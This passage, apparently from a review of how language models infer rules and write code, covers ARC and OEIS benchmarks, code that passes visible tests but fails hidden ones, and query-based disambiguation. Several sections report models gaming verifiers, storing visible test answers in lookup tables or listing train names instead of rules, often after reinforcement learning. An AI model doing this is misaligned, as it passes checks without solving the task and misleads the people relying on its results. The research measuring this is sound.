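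For the new tasks, a member of the team checked at least 50 generated grids against the intended rule. Other members tried each task but only had to produce the correct output for the test grid. Nobody measured how often a person's rule would also pass the further grids, so we can't tell how much of the 48% comes from poor guesses by the models.

For 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4's programs had passed the standard set of further grids, Beger and colleagues ran the programs on up to 10,000 additional grids and found no new failures. But errors can appear much later, as in the program for primes that accepts 341.

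### What the rise in ARC scores shows

The best models have improved very quickly on ARC. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, of 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 and 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Low scores from a few years ago are a poor guide to how well current models infer a hidden rule from a few examples. Beger and colleagues tested models older than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly at low reasoning effort, so the newest models may do much better on the new tasks in that study.

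The same rise is weaker evidence about number sequences. The usual ARC score gives credit if either of two submitted grids is correct, which partly makes up for ambiguous examples. A solver with two attempts at the circle problem could answer both 32 and 31 and get credit whichever rule the author had in mind. A program for a sequence can give only one of those answers. It also has to be correct at much later positions, while ARC grids are at most 30 by 30.

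ARC tasks also have rules that people can guess, so a model does well on them if its prior resembles a person's. There is some evidence of this resemblance on simpler problems. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, found that language models matched people's behavior when learning logical rules from labeled examples at least as well as the best Bayesian models did. Such a prior will help with many sequences, but not with the circle, because people also tend to continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32.

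### From a description to code

A description can help a model by narrowing the choice of rule, but it can also prompt the model to recall code from its training data. *CodeARC* (2025), a set of 1,114 functions for models to infer from examples, leaves out descriptions for this reason.

O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks*, tested models on 1,000 OEIS sequences. The models worked from the definitions and comments in the entries, and the listed values served as tests. Half of the sequences are among the oldest in the OEIS. The other half entered it after July 2024, so the models are less likely to have trained on them. Each half contains 250 sequences labeled "easy" in the OEIS and 250 labeled "hard".

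The score for a sequence is the share of its tested values that the program computes correctly within a time limit. If the program contains a lookup table of the sequence's terms, the whole sequence scores zero. These are results for the recent sequences with a limit of four seconds:

| Model | Easy: average score | Easy: all values right | Hard: average score | Hard: all values right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
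| o3 | 73.6 | 68.4% | 29.7 | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.3 | 66.0% | 30.3 | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 63.8 | 56.8% | 31.7 | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.2 | 54.8% | 22.0 | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.6 | 46.0% | 15.3 | 1.2% |

On the easy sequences, o3's average score was close to the percentage of sequences it got completely right, so most of its programs either got every value right or scored very low. On the hard sequences, its average score was 29.7, but it got every value right for only 11 of 250, so many of its programs must have produced some correct values and missed others.

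A program that uses the correct rule can still appear to fail at extrapolation if it runs too slowly. O'Malley and colleagues compare two programs for the primes that have both a square and a cube between them and the next prime. The first is 7, because 8 and 9 lie between 7 and 11. Llama-405B wrote code that computes the sequence correctly but repeats so much work that it runs out of time, and values computed after the time limit earn no credit. o3's program also uses the right rule, but it stores the primes it has already checked and finishes within the limit.

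Raising the time limit from half a second to four seconds lifted o3's average on the hard sequences only from 26.2 to 29.7. Slow code could still explain many of the missing values. If a program checks every subset of n objects, for example, its running time doubles each time n goes up by 1, so eight times as much time gives only three more values (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). Measuring how often the rule itself is wrong would require a much longer limit or a separate check of each program's logic.

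### Lookup tables on hard sequences

Hard sequences also led models to store values instead of computing them. For some, such as the Ramsey numbers, nobody knows an efficient method, and a table of remembered values is the easiest way to pass a test on the listed terms. Models can also store answers in ordinary coding tasks, even though the description asks for a general program.

| Model | Lookup tables, easy | Lookup tables, hard |
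|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2% | 22.0% |
| o3 | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| o1 | 2.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

O'Malley and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to detect the tables. With instructions alone, GPT-4o's judgments matched one researcher's 86% of the time. After they added six sequences with a human verdict on each, agreement on new cases rose to 95%. The remaining 5% error rate is larger than most of the rates on easy sequences, so the differences between 2.4% and 3.2% mean little, but it is far too small to explain the 37.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The detector flagged none of GPT-5's programs for the 500 recent sequences, which suggests that it rarely mistakes ordinary code for a table, at least when the code is in GPT-5's style.

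On the hard sequences, o3 used lookup tables more often than o1, even though it scored higher. GPT-5 used none, but it got every value right on only 4.4% of the hard sequences, the same as o3. Avoiding lookup tables removes one kind of false success, but the model still needs a method that works and runs fast enough.

GPT-5 pro, meant to be a stronger version of GPT-5, averaged only 5.8 on the benchmark's hard sequences, compared with 31.7 for GPT-5. A problem with the test run seems more likely than a real difference of that size. All the models in these tables date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe 2026 models.

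### Carrying out a rule from the prompt

Barman and colleagues, who began from Kripke's argument about following rules, also ran tests in which the prompt supplied the procedure. One of these was ordinary column addition, starting from the right. In Python the procedure is roughly:

```python
def add(a, b, carry=0, out=""):
    if a == 0 and b == 0:
        return "1" + out if carry else out
    t = a % 10 + b % 10 + carry
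    return add(a // 10, b // 10, t // 10, str(t % 10) + out)
```

`a % 10` is the last digit of a, and `a // 10` is a without its last digit. For 95 + 17, the first step adds 5 and 7, writes 2 and carries 1. The next step adds 9, 1 and the carried 1, writes 1 and carries 1 again. No digits remain, so the final carry goes in front and the answer is 112.

The models had to carry out these steps in text, writing down the state at each one and then the sum. There were 100 problems for each length. Qwen3-32B, an open model, got 90% of the sums right when the numbers had five digits and 39% when they had 35. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to zero over the same range.

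A constant error rate per column would explain much of Qwen's decline. A 35-digit sum has seven times as many columns as a five-digit one. If each group of five columns independently had a 90% chance of being right, all seven would be right 0.9^7, or 48%, of the time, not far above Qwen's 39%. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama, but it got no 35-digit sums right, so its error rate per column rose as the numbers got longer.

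The written steps show that Qwen mostly wasn't following the procedure. Barman and colleagues report that only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps, though an appendix seems to contradict this by reporting no correct records even under looser scoring. Across all lengths, Qwen removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but its carry was right in only 49.4% of the steps, about as often as if it had always written the same value. For 55,900 + 40,560, it added a zero to the output at every step and ended with a record that would return 100,000, but it still gave the correct answer, 96,460, so it must have found the sum in some other way.

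Barman and colleagues also asked for the sums without supplying the procedure. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 26% right when it answered directly and 14% when it planned and worked step by step, so the supplied procedure helped that model with long numbers. The other models usually did better with one of the two simpler prompts than with the procedure.

In a set of geometry problems, the prompt stated a test, such as the condition for three points to lie on a line. Here too, a correct answer did not always mean that the model had applied the test properly. OLMo-2-32B gave the correct yes or no 57.4% of the time, little better than guessing, but supported its answer with a sound calculation in only 17.6% of cases. Qwen3-8B answered correctly in 66.2% of cases and did so with a sound calculation in 64.8%, so nearly all of its correct answers came from applying the test properly.

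In another experiment, the models had to write the rule themselves by turning a word problem into a formula. They then received their formula back with the numbers from a similar problem and calculated the answer. For example, if a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 53 and 89 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each, the formula (a − b − c) × d gives $3,485. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. With those formulas, it calculated 181 answers correctly when the numbers were ordinary, but only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits. An interpreter running the same formulas would have got all 191 right.

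Errors with longer numbers also depend on how a network keeps track of positions. Barman and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums of up to 20 digits. It got 76% of such sums right but none with 21 or 22 digits. A version with added markers to help it line up the columns got 73% right at those lengths and 34% at 23 or 24 digits. The markers contain no instructions for carrying, so the first version failed at least partly because it had trouble lining up digits.

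These were open models, not the strongest available, and Qwen ran without its extended reasoning, which might have caught some of the errors, so the rates don't apply to leading systems.

### What running the code fixes

If a model writes the addition procedure as code and an interpreter runs it, the 35th column is no harder than the first. But running the code doesn't help if the model has chosen the wrong rule. At position 35, a program that doubles each term returns 17,179,869,184, while the greatest number of regions made by joining 35 points on a circle is 52,956.

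One of Beger and colleagues' tests shows both kinds of error in a newer model. They gave GPT-5.4 an output grid and asked for an input that would produce it. In 80 cases the input was wrong even though the model had separately written a program for that task that passed all the examples and the test grid. In 28 of the 80, running this program on the proposed input would have revealed the mistake. In the other 52, the program turned the input into the requested output, but the reference program for the task did not. The model's program had passed every example and the test grid, but on that input its rule was different from the intended one. (Some of these inputs may be unlike any grid the task's author had in mind.)

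## Audits of code that passes its visible tests

Programmers usually check code the way ARC checks a rule, by running it on a few inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. A test suite covers only finitely many inputs, so a wrong program can pass every test. Most programming tasks also include a written description, but in practice the tests determine whether a program counts as correct.

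Visible tests are available to whoever writes or selects a program. Hidden tests are extra tests that check the program afterwards, just as the later terms of a sequence check a rule inferred from the first few.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example in which ChatGPT had to return the numbers that two lists share, in ascending order. A shortened version of its program is:

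```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(shared))
```

It passes the first three of these tests and fails the last:

| First list | Second list | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

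The last line of the program turns the sorted list back into a set, and a Python set doesn't keep its elements in order. For a small set, the standard interpreter puts each whole number into one of eight slots, based on its remainder when divided by 8, and then reads the slots in order. The numbers 0 to 7 come out in ascending order, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out before 1. Adding more tests wouldn't reveal the error if the shared numbers were always between 0 and 7.

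### From repair tools to EvalPlus

Researchers studied this problem before language models wrote much code. Automated repair tools take a faulty program and a test suite, and search for a change that makes every test pass. One of them, GenProg, has no description of what the program should do other than the tests. It deletes code or copies it from elsewhere in the program, and builds on the changes that pass more tests.

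*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested two similar program-repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, on faulty versions of six small C programs from a university programming course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and the researchers built the other mostly with a tool that analyzes a reference solution. The repair tools used only the instructor's tests. Repaired programs that passed all of those tests passed a median of 75% of the other suite, for both tools. Repairs were worse when the tools had fewer of the instructor's tests. If a program already passed most of the instructor's tests, the tools were more likely to break behavior that only the other suite checked than to fix it.

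The students' own corrections also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than they did. The students could see how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but not the tests themselves, so they had no expected outputs to copy into their programs. A program can therefore overfit its tests even when the programmer is trying to solve the whole task.

Liu and colleagues built a system called EvalPlus to look for the same problem in code from language models. They started with HumanEval, a standard benchmark of 164 small Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. ChatGPT suggested about 30 inputs per task, and EvalPlus made random changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. Reference solutions then supplied the correct outputs. This raised the average to 764 tests per task, and scores fell:

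| Model | Passed original tests | Also passed added tests | Share of accepted programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 12% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 6% |

(The last column is calculated from the other two.) The added tests also changed the ranking, moving both CodeLlama models above ChatGPT.

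The choice of inputs mattered more than the number of tests. Liu and colleagues reduced the suite to about 16 tests per task, and GPT-4 still scored only 78.0%. When they chose tests solely to cover as many branches of the code as the full suite did, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, so these tests missed most of its wrong programs. Tests that had caught other models' mistakes caught many more, lowering the score to 78.7%. In the `common` example, any single test runs every line, but only some inputs expose the error, so running all the code isn't enough.

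### Accepted patches in larger projects

HumanEval tasks are short, and the models in that study are now old. Later audits have examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. A system receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and writes a patch, or set of code changes. The benchmark then runs the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the problem.

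Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked accepted patches from three systems. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then used a language model to write tests on which a patch and the developers' fix would behave differently, and found such distinguishing inputs for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't always an error, because the description may allow more than one fix. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong. An earlier manual analysis of 251 patches from a system using GPT-4, summarized in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that 12.75% were wrong but passed.

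*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, found a higher failure rate. It covered 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. GPT-5 wrote tests for code that the original tests had missed. It also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. Of the accepted patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the strengthened suite. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

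One of these tasks was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, but the original test used only "secret", which is text. Twenty-five patches passed that test without converting the password, then failed the new test, which used a password that wasn't text.

A more thorough audit tends to find more wrong patches. An earlier set of added tests, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. Even 19.8% may be too low, since the strengthened test suites can also miss bugs. It could also include some correct patches that the new tests wrongly reject. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that the added tests for 53 were too specific to the developers' fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks entirely still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%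 of the total.

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified, and the best system solved only 45.9% of it. But strengthening the tests for 150 of its tasks lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. This audit covered only systems from 2025 or earlier, so the error rate may be different for 2026 models.

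### Choosing from many candidates

A common way to improve a model's results is to generate many candidate programs and keep one that passes the tests. Suppose each candidate for a task has probability c of being correct and probability w of being wrong but passing anyway. If correct programs always pass, the share of passing programs that are wrong is w / (c + w). With w fixed at 2%, this share rises quickly as correct programs become rarer:

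| Chance that a candidate is correct | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 4% | 17% | 50% | 91% |

For a number sequence, w is the chance that a candidate has a wrong rule that fits all the shown terms. Showing more terms lowers w, but it can't raise c if the model hardly ever writes the right rule.

Drawing more candidates for one task doesn't change the share, but it does change which tasks get an accepted program. Imagine 50 easy tasks, where 60% of candidates are correct and no wrong ones pass, and 50 hard tasks, where 1% are correct and 2% are wrong but pass. The system draws candidates until one passes or it reaches a limit. On average, the results would be:

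| Limit on attempts | Tasks with an accepted program | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 | 30.5 | 1.0 | 3% |
| 10 | 63.1 | 54.4 | 8.8 | 14% |
| 100 | 97.6 | 65.9 | 31.7 | 33% |

For almost every easy task, at least one of the first ten programs passes the visible tests. Most of the programs that pass after that are for hard tasks, and two-thirds of those programs are wrong.

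In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in real models. They drew at least 200 programs per task, selected programs that passed HumanEval's original tests, and checked those with the tests from EvalPlus. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests, and this share grew with the number of attempts. Some models therefore couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they generated.

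The best limit on attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, a limit of three attempts produces the best total in the invented example. At the same ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five or fewer for all four models they compared. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

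*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) examined programs that two small Qwen models wrote for competition problems and found that wrong programs tended to fail broadly, so one test was about as useful as another. This lowers w and is some evidence that a few quick tests can catch most bad code. But the finding is an average over wrong programs, including those that fail almost every test. The few that pass every visible test may have much narrower errors, like the one in `common`.

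As in Li and Ellis's tests, some tasks have no correct candidate to select. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed all 500 attempts at 57% of the tasks in LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, so any program that passed the visible tests for one of those tasks was wrong. On another benchmark, BigCodeBench, correct and incorrect programs often gave the same results on model-written tests, which then provided no basis for choosing between them.

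### Training that rewards the visible cases

Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to write programs that pass the visible tests without implementing the right rule. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers, and training makes answers that pass more probable. If the checker uses only the visible cases, a program that stores their outputs in a list gets the same reward as one that implements the rule. On a hard problem, the model may find the list far more often than the rule. Rewarding close fit caused a similar problem in TPSR's search for formulas, but RLVR changes the model's prior, so the effect can carry over to new problems.

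*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, gives the direction each train travels and asks for a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the trains that go east by name. To detect such answers, the researchers consistently renamed every train and car and checked the same answer again. Renaming breaks a list of the old names but doesn't affect a rule about red cars.

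There were 250 puzzles at each of four levels of difficulty. The table shows how many answers passed the original check but failed after the renaming:

| Model | Hard puzzles solved | Failed after renaming, medium | Failed after renaming, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
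| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.5 solved about as few hard puzzles as GPT-5 nano but never listed the trains, so low ability can't be the whole explanation for listing them. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR, but they had to presume that OpenAI used it for the GPT-5 models. They knew how the OLMo models were trained, and OLMo-3 32B never gave a list despite its RLVR training. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, gave 13 lists across all 1,000 puzzles. More reasoning effort made GPT-5 mini list trains more often, but it also solved many more puzzles, so the extra computation didn't go only into shortcuts.

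A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in whether the checker supplying the reward used the original names or changed ones. In the run rewarded on the original names, scores under both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original names kept rising while the score on the changed names leveled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the run rewarded on the changed names, the gap stayed near zero. The checker alone can therefore determine whether training strengthens this behavior. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one fairly small model, so larger models may respond differently.

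Similar behavior appears in ordinary coding tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured reward hacking, meaning answers that exploit the check instead of solving the task, on problems from the practice site LeetCode. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the rate was 14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after RLVR and about 10% for two other small models. The rates were higher on HumanEval, possibly because shortcuts are harder to carry out on LeetCode's more difficult problems.

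### Wrong rules and stored answers

A failed hidden test shows that a program is wrong, but not whether its author tried to find a general rule. The pattern of failures is more informative. `common` passes every test in which the shared numbers are below 8, while a table of its three visible cases would fail nearly every new test. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, holds back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the model. A program that passes the visible tests and fails all the held-back ones probably just stores the visible cases, and reading its code can usually show whether it does.

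*X-Coder* (2026) reports both kinds of evidence for a model trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers read 700 of its programs for LiveCodeBench problems and found 56 that contained stored sample answers and four that returned a constant or some other trivial guess. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other, which also contained a correct general method, passed. Overall, 134 of the 700 programs failed, so stored answers and trivial guesses account for 44% of the failures. The other 75 had different causes, such as a wrong method or a program that ran too slowly.

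The errors in SWE-bench patches look mostly like incomplete or mistaken fixes. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the patches their tests had rejected and classed 47 as errors of logic and 35 as fixes that handled the main case but missed others. The systems never received the tests that decided their scores, which makes storage less likely, although a model could have seen some of those tests during training. Yu and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for passing tests encourages shallow fixes. Confirming this would take a comparison like the one between the two OLMo runs, rather than finished patches alone, because a model without such training could make the same mistakes.

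Renaming can reveal a stored list of names, but it can't confirm that a rule is the intended one. Suppose every eastbound train in a puzzle has a car that is both red and short, and no westbound train has a red car or a short one. "Has a red car" and "has a short car" both fit the examples before and after renaming. A model that picks the wrong rule has made an ordinary wrong guess, which only a new train with a long red car or a short blue one would reveal. Number sequences can't be renamed in the same way because a term's position is part of the rule.

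Changing the task slightly is another way to test whether a model has learned a general method. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, wrote 60 question templates with adjustable values. One asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list from one index to another, such as 1 to 8. They checked each answer with fixed tests and compared it with a reference solution on random inputs. All 22 models solved some versions of a question but not others. This suggests that solving one version doesn't guarantee a reliable method for the rest, but it doesn't show whether gaps in the training data or faulty reasoning caused the failures.

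### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also be too narrow. The 53 SWE-bench tasks that Yu and colleagues corrected included added tests that required details of the developers' own fix. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message that the task didn't specify, so a model that solved the problem with different wording would fail.

A wrong reference solution causes the same problem. Liu and colleagues found errors in the reference solutions for 18 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. One of these solutions checks whether a date is valid, and contains this condition:

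```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so the condition rejects day 31 in every month, not only in the four listed. The solution treats December 31, 1999 as invalid, for example. If a test took its expected answer for that date from this code, a correct program would fail it. HumanEval's original tests for the task had not revealed the mistake.

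Adding tests often means that fewer wrong programs pass but more correct ones are rejected. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes tests generated for 257 training problems. The tests cut the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%, but on 134 of the problems they also rejected some programs already known to be correct. On one problem, they rejected 26 wrong programs and three correct ones.

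Whether this is a good trade depends on what the tests are for. Suppose one candidate in ten is correct. At the original average rate, 43% of passing programs would be wrong, compared with 16% at the lower rate, or 17% if the new tests also rejected a tenth of the correct programs. Someone choosing from many candidates can easily accept losing some correct programs, because another may turn up. But on a benchmark that allows one answer per task, every correct program the tests reject lowers the score.

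In training, a faulty test can reduce the reward for the right rule. *X-Coder* estimates that 5.27% of the tests in its training data are wrongly labeled. If a problem has 20 tests and such errors are independent, a correct program has about a 34% chance of passing all of them, which an all-or-nothing reward would require. *X-Coder* instead rewards the fraction of tests passed, so a correct program still earns about 95% of the maximum on average.

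## Trials of ways to reduce the ambiguity

Adding tests in bulk catches some wrong programs, but one well-chosen example can separate all the candidates at once. Suppose a model has proposed three programs for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. They compute doubling, the circle regions (R_4) and R_5, which adds up the first six entries in a row of Pascal's triangle:

| Position n | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 16 | 32 | 64 |
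| R_4 | 16 | 31 | 57 |
| R_5 | 16 | 32 | 63 |

If the sixth term is 31, only R_4 is left. If it is 32, doubling and R_5 both remain, and another term is needed. The seventh term is a better choice because all three programs give different values there.

### Choosing the next example

The same reasoning works as an algorithm. It starts with programs that fit, finds the position where they give the most different values, asks for the right value there, discards the programs that got it wrong, and repeats:

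```python
def narrow(programs, positions, oracle):
    while True:
        best = max(positions, key=lambda n: len({f(n) for f in programs}))
        if len({f(best) for f in programs}) <= 1:
            return programs
        answer = oracle(best)
        programs = [f for f in programs if f(best) == answer]
```

The oracle is any source of correct answers, such as a user or an existing program whose code is hidden. The loop ends when the remaining programs give the same answer at every listed position, or when none are left because all were wrong.

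Each question adds a new term, so this method reduces the underdetermination instead of guessing which rule is meant. But it can only choose among rules that someone has proposed, and the oracle has to know the answer. The most informative questions may also be the hardest to answer. The value at position 100 would distinguish doubling and every rule from R_4 to R_98 from one another, but a person finding it by hand for the circle regions would have to count 3,926,176 of them.

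Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, built this loop around a constraint solver, software that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver combined components from a fixed library into a program that fit the examples, then looked for a second program that also fit and an input on which the two differed. The oracle supplied the output for that input. The search ended if the solver could show that no such second program existed. This is a stronger result than running out of candidates, because it covers every program the library can express. The method still gives a wrong program if the library can't express the right one.

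A related method, counterexample-guided synthesis, goes back to Armando Solar-Lezama's 2008 thesis on program sketching. A verifier checks a candidate against a specification and returns an input on which the candidate violates the specification. The next candidate must handle that input correctly. This method needs only one candidate at a time, but it requires a specification, which isn't needed to find an input that distinguishes two candidates.

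*CodeARC* lets language models use both kinds of question. A model starts with ten examples of a hidden Python function and can get the function's output on inputs it chooses, up to 30 examples in total. It can also submit up to two attempts at the program. After each submission, testing tools search for an input on which the program differs from the hidden function and return any counterexample to the model.

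This setup measures how often a program that fits the examples is wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted two versions of each of the 1,114 functions. Its first program reproduced the ten examples for 1,506 of the 2,228 problems, but the testing tools found an error in 640 (42%) of those programs. After further questions and a second attempt, the model solved 56.1% of all the problems. With no more than ten examples, it still solved 51.3%, so much of the gain probably came from the counterexamples.

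Some of the counterexamples involve inputs that the function's author may never have considered. One hidden function checked whether the elements of a list were all different by turning the list into a set, which causes an error if the elements are themselves lists. A model's first program compared the elements in pairs, which avoided the error. The testing tools counted this as a difference, and the model switched to using a set. Its first program may have been just as good for finding duplicates.

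### Asking the most informative question

The models in *CodeARC* decide for themselves what to ask. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, replaced that decision with a calculation. They sample programs from a language model, run them on a set of inputs and group those that give the same outputs. Each group's share of the total weight estimates the probability that it contains the right program. The algorithm then asks about the input whose answer it expects to be most informative, measured by the entropy

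−Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of the programs, by weight, that return y. If doubling, R_4 and R_5 have equal weight, the sixth term gives 0.92 bits on average and the seventh gives 1.58. The algorithm drops every program that the answer rules out, samples more if too few are left, and stops once one group has more than half the weight.

Fewer questions are needed when the right group is more likely at the start. If no answer to any question has a probability above one half, each correct answer at least doubles the right group's share of the probability. A group that starts at 1 in 1,000 therefore needs at most nine questions to pass one half, since 2^9 is 512. This is a special case of a bound that Chan and Cotterell prove.

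The stopping rule can also end the search too early. A learner that gives doubling a probability of 98% after seeing 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 will stop without asking anything. If the list came from the circle, the learner will return the wrong rule, which one more term would have ruled out. Chan and Cotterell show that, given exact probabilities, their method returns a wrong group only if that group fits every answer and started with more weight than the right one.

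They tested the algorithm on the version of *CodeARC* without function names and compared it with the benchmark's own procedure, in which the model picks its questions. These are the results with ten examples at the start:

| Model | Solved, model's own questions | Solved, calculated questions | Examples seen, own | Examples seen, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.5% | 17.6% | 27.6 | 25.1 |
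| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 27.3% | 26.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 32.2% | 27.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.9% | 41.5% | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Olmo3-7B | 11.3% | 33.2% | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 26.4% | 22.6% | 22.9 | 23.7 |

Five of the six models did better with the algorithm, even though it could submit only one program and never received a counterexample. The sixth, Ministral-8B, did worse. The algorithm sampled about 110 programs per problem, while the models on their own submitted three or fewer.

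The choice of question explains only part of the improvement. When Chan and Cotterell kept the pool of programs but chose the inputs at random or for variety, accuracy was about the same. The calculated questions mainly saved effort, since each was guaranteed to give 0.70 to 0.99 bits of information, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 for the alternatives. Accuracy was lower when they returned the largest group at the start without asking any questions.

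Most runs still failed. Depending on the model and the number of starting examples, 34% to 63% of runs ended with a wrong program, and in 13% to 49% none of the sampled programs fit the examples. The six models tested were all small and open, so a stronger model might generate the right program more often and benefit more from the questions.

Agreement on the chosen inputs is also weak evidence of agreement on very different ones. Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the error rate for new inputs drawn in the same way as the test set. If a sequence were tested at positions drawn from the first 30, that limit would not apply to position 1,000.

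### Who answers the questions

Working out the right output for a complicated input can be tedious. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, instead ask the user multiple-choice questions about a program's behavior. In their example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own, and shows one edited photo. That photo also fits programs that leave unblurred anyone who is smiling, anyone who is blonde, or whoever is furthest left.

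Their tool, Socrates, describes an imaginary photo of three people. Alice is blonde and smiling but not furthest left, the second is smiling and furthest left but not blonde, and the third is blonde but neither smiling nor furthest left. Each of the four programs would leave a different set of these faces unblurred, so Alice's answer identifies one program.

Barnaby and colleagues report that the Socrates method found the intended program every time across four kinds of task, including editing images and rearranging tables. Earlier methods that asked for labeled examples failed on up to 36% of the tasks. Users also answered Socrates' questions 38% more accurately. The method assumes that the intended program is in a finite set of candidates.

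Similar questions could help with sequences. Someone who wants the circle-region sequence may not know that the seventh term is 57, but can probably say whether the points are evenly spaced or placed to give as many regions as possible, which is enough to tell the two versions of the problem apart.

*Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) describes SYNTRA, a system that resolves the ambiguity without asking a person. It is for cases where the inputs are already known, such as a spreadsheet column that someone has only begun to fill in. SYNTRA samples programs that fit the first examples and runs them on the remaining inputs. A second language model then takes one input for which the programs give different outputs and picks the output that seems right.

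One task is to turn "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" into "State: Minnesota". A program that copies the word just before the bracket fits this example, and so does one that copies everything between the comma and the bracket. They differ on "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)", where the first returns "State: Jersey". A language model can easily choose between the two outputs because it has learned the names of the states.

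SYNTRA chooses the input that eliminates the most candidates in the worst case. Suppose the possible answers for one input divide ten candidates into groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1, and those for another divide them into two groups of five. SYNTRA would choose the second input, because any answer removes five candidates. The entropy rule would choose the first because it gives 1.36 bits on average instead of 1, though the answer might remove only three candidates.

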